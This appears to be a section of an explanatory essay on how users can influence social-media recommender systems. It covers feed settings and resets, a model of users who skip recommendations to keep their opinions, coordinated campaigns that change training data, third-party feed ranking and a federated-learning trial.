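A chronological feed has its own bias towards accounts that post often. Suppose someone follows 200 accounts, of which 10 post thirty times a day and the other 190 post once. Those 10 accounts produce 300 of the day's 490 posts, so 5% of the accounts fill 61% of the feed. The user could easily miss important news from a relative who posts once a day.

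In the experiments described earlier, Facebook's chronological feed had fewer uncivil posts but more posts from untrustworthy sources, and Twitter users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, except for political posts. People who turn the algorithm off also keep following the accounts it led them to follow.

Most people are probably better off choosing their default feed than being required to use a chronological one. But if the only options are a chronological feed and one ranked for engagement, anyone who wants recommendations chosen for something else has no suitable option.

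### Settings, resets and skipping

Most apps offer a "not interested" button. Loupia (2026) reports in *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* that TikTok may keep recommending weight-loss videos after a user presses the button under one. Isola found that TikTok's report measures such tools by how many people use them and does not show whether those users' feeds change.

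The "not interested" button could fail if the model treats each press as just one more piece of evidence. If someone has watched 60 weight-loss videos to the end and pressed the button on two, such a model will predict that she likes them. To make the button work as people expect, the operator has to give a press far more influence than an ordinary response, or treat it as an instruction to filter the subject out.

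Some apps, including TikTok and Instagram, also let users reset their recommendations. A reset removes or discounts the stored history, but it doesn't remove followed accounts or change what the model has learned from other users. It works best for people whose recommendations don't match their tastes. If the old feed has already changed what a user likes, her first hour of viewing after the reset will start to rebuild that feed.

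Users can also protect their tastes by ignoring recommendations. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model a "reactive" user who clicks less once she notices that her opinion has moved. Without social influence, the opinion *x* changes as follows:

after a click: new x = α·x₀ + β·x + (1 − α − β)·u

after a skip: new x = (α·x₀ + β·x) / (α + β)

Here *x₀* is her original opinion and *u* is the position of the recommended item, both on a scale from −1 to 1. α and β set how strongly her original and current opinions influence her next one. Whenever her opinion ends up at least δ from *x₀*, she divides her probability of clicking by a fixed number.

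For example, let *x₀* = 0, *u* = 1, α = 0.4 and β = 0.3. A user who clicks on everything drifts to an opinion of 0.43. A reactive user also starts by clicking on everything, but she halves her click probability whenever her opinion is 0.2 or more from where it began. Her first click moves her to 0.3. Each later click also takes her past 0.2, and each skip brings her back below it. Her click probability therefore halves with every click, and she clicks on only about ten of the first 1,000 items.

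A user can keep her opinion by almost giving up the feed. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that her probability of clicking falls to zero if the recommendations and the opinions of the people around her are far enough from her original opinion. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much she values the content compared with keeping her opinion. Her friends can still pass the feed's influence on to her, because they keep clicking.

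The proof assumes that the platform keeps recommending the same thing, whereas a real recommender would respond to the skips by recommending something else. Protection also depends on the pull back to *x₀*, because if α were 0, skipping would leave her wherever she had drifted to. She also has to notice the drift, and on an app that plays videos automatically, she sees part of each video before she can skip it.

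### Acting together to change the training data

Some users try to change what other people see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had deliberately engaged with something, or avoided engaging with it, to influence others' feeds. The respondents came from a website that pays people to take part in research, so the share among all users may differ. Users also organise campaigns, such as one by book fans on TikTok to promote marginalised authors.

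The researchers study a recommender that simplifies a table of users' ratings by keeping only its strongest patterns. The cut-off represents the limits of the recommender's exploration. A pattern's strength is its singular value. If unrated items count as 0, the pattern formed by a separate group of *a* users who all give the same *b* items a rating of 1 has a singular value of √(a × b).

Suppose 90 readers like the same 10 popular books and 10 readers like the same 2 niche books. The strengths of these two patterns are √(90 × 10) = 30 and √(10 × 2) ≈ 4.5. If the system drops every pattern with a strength below 5, it loses the niche readers' taste and can only offer them popular books.

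Now 20 of the mainstream readers also give one niche book a rating of 1. The second pattern's strength rises to about 5.5, so the system keeps it and recommends that book to the niche readers. The 20 helpers still get popular books. If they had rated the niche book 2 instead, the system would have started recommending it to them as well.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a campaign improves some users' recommendations without making anyone else's worse. Although the campaign is a protest, it can also benefit the platform by increasing engagement.

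They tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a website where readers list and rate books. The collective was 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular young-adult books. Each member added one of 10 niche books, plus older titles by one, three or seven of the niche authors. A language model trained on the altered data gave niche readers considerably better recommendations, and its overall accuracy hardly fell. However, no real campaign could realistically recruit 80% of mainstream readers.

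Even a small group of users can influence what a model learns if they use a rare signal. Moritz Hardt and others introduced this theory of "algorithmic collective action" in 2023. Suppose 100 of a platform's 10 million users would normally combine two hashtags, and a group of 10,000 agrees to use the same pair on posts about a local strike. The group is only 0.1% of users but writes 99% of the posts with that pair, so the model will learn whatever association the group wants. In the 2023 experiments, which used CVs from a website for freelancers, very small groups could strongly influence what a model learned.

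The signal gives the group control over posts that carry it, but much less over anything else. The operator can also filter out the coordinated data or change a weight, and the group then has to start again. The operator has little choice but to resist some groups, because a bot farm or a political party can use the same method as the book fans.

### Letting someone else do the ranking

An operator could also keep running the network but let users choose who ranks their feed. Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, already lets people pick feeds built by outsiders. Browser extensions have let outsiders rank feeds on larger networks without the operator's permission, as in the experiment by Stray and colleagues, but only on desktop computers. Ranking on phones would need the operator's cooperation.

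An outside ranking service takes over the score weights and some of the boosts from the operator. If the operator still chooses the candidate posts, the service cannot show any post the operator has left out. The service would also start without the operator's log, so its predictions would be worse, but giving it the log would expose users' histories to another company. Sharing friends' private posts is a harder problem, because those friends have not chosen the service. The service also has to earn money, and if it were funded by advertising, it would have the same reason as the operator to maximise viewing time.

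Federated learning trains a recommender without collecting users' histories in one place. Each user's device trains a model on that user's history and sends only the model changes to a central server, which averages them and returns the result. Slokom and Bellogin (2026), in *Beyond Centralization*, tried this for 53 days with 22 people in six countries and a catalogue of 8,807 titles. The devices added random noise to the changes to make it harder to work out a person's viewing from them. Participants could switch between ordinary personalised recommendations and a list that reserved 60% of its places for a variety of genres, or stop sharing with the group.

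Participants made 248 changes to their settings, about 11 each, and rated the system 3.93 out of 5. They clicked on 65.37% of the personalised recommendations and 62.07% of the more varied ones. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that users prefer personalisation, but the trial included only 1,867 recommendations. If each mode supplied half, chance could easily produce a gap of 3.3 points. Clicks are also an odd test of a system meant to give people a say in what it optimises, and the time participants chose to spend in each mode would have been more informative.

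The trial shows that such a system can run, but it had no centralised recommender for comparison, so nobody knows how much accuracy the participants gave up for their privacy. It also used a film catalogue, which is far easier to rank on a home device than a collection of billions of short videos that changes by the minute.

Each device's model still learns from responses to its own recommendations, so the feedback loop continues on a smaller scale. Users also lack full control, because someone has to write the software, decide which ranking modes to offer and run the server that combines the updates. In this trial the researchers did all three.
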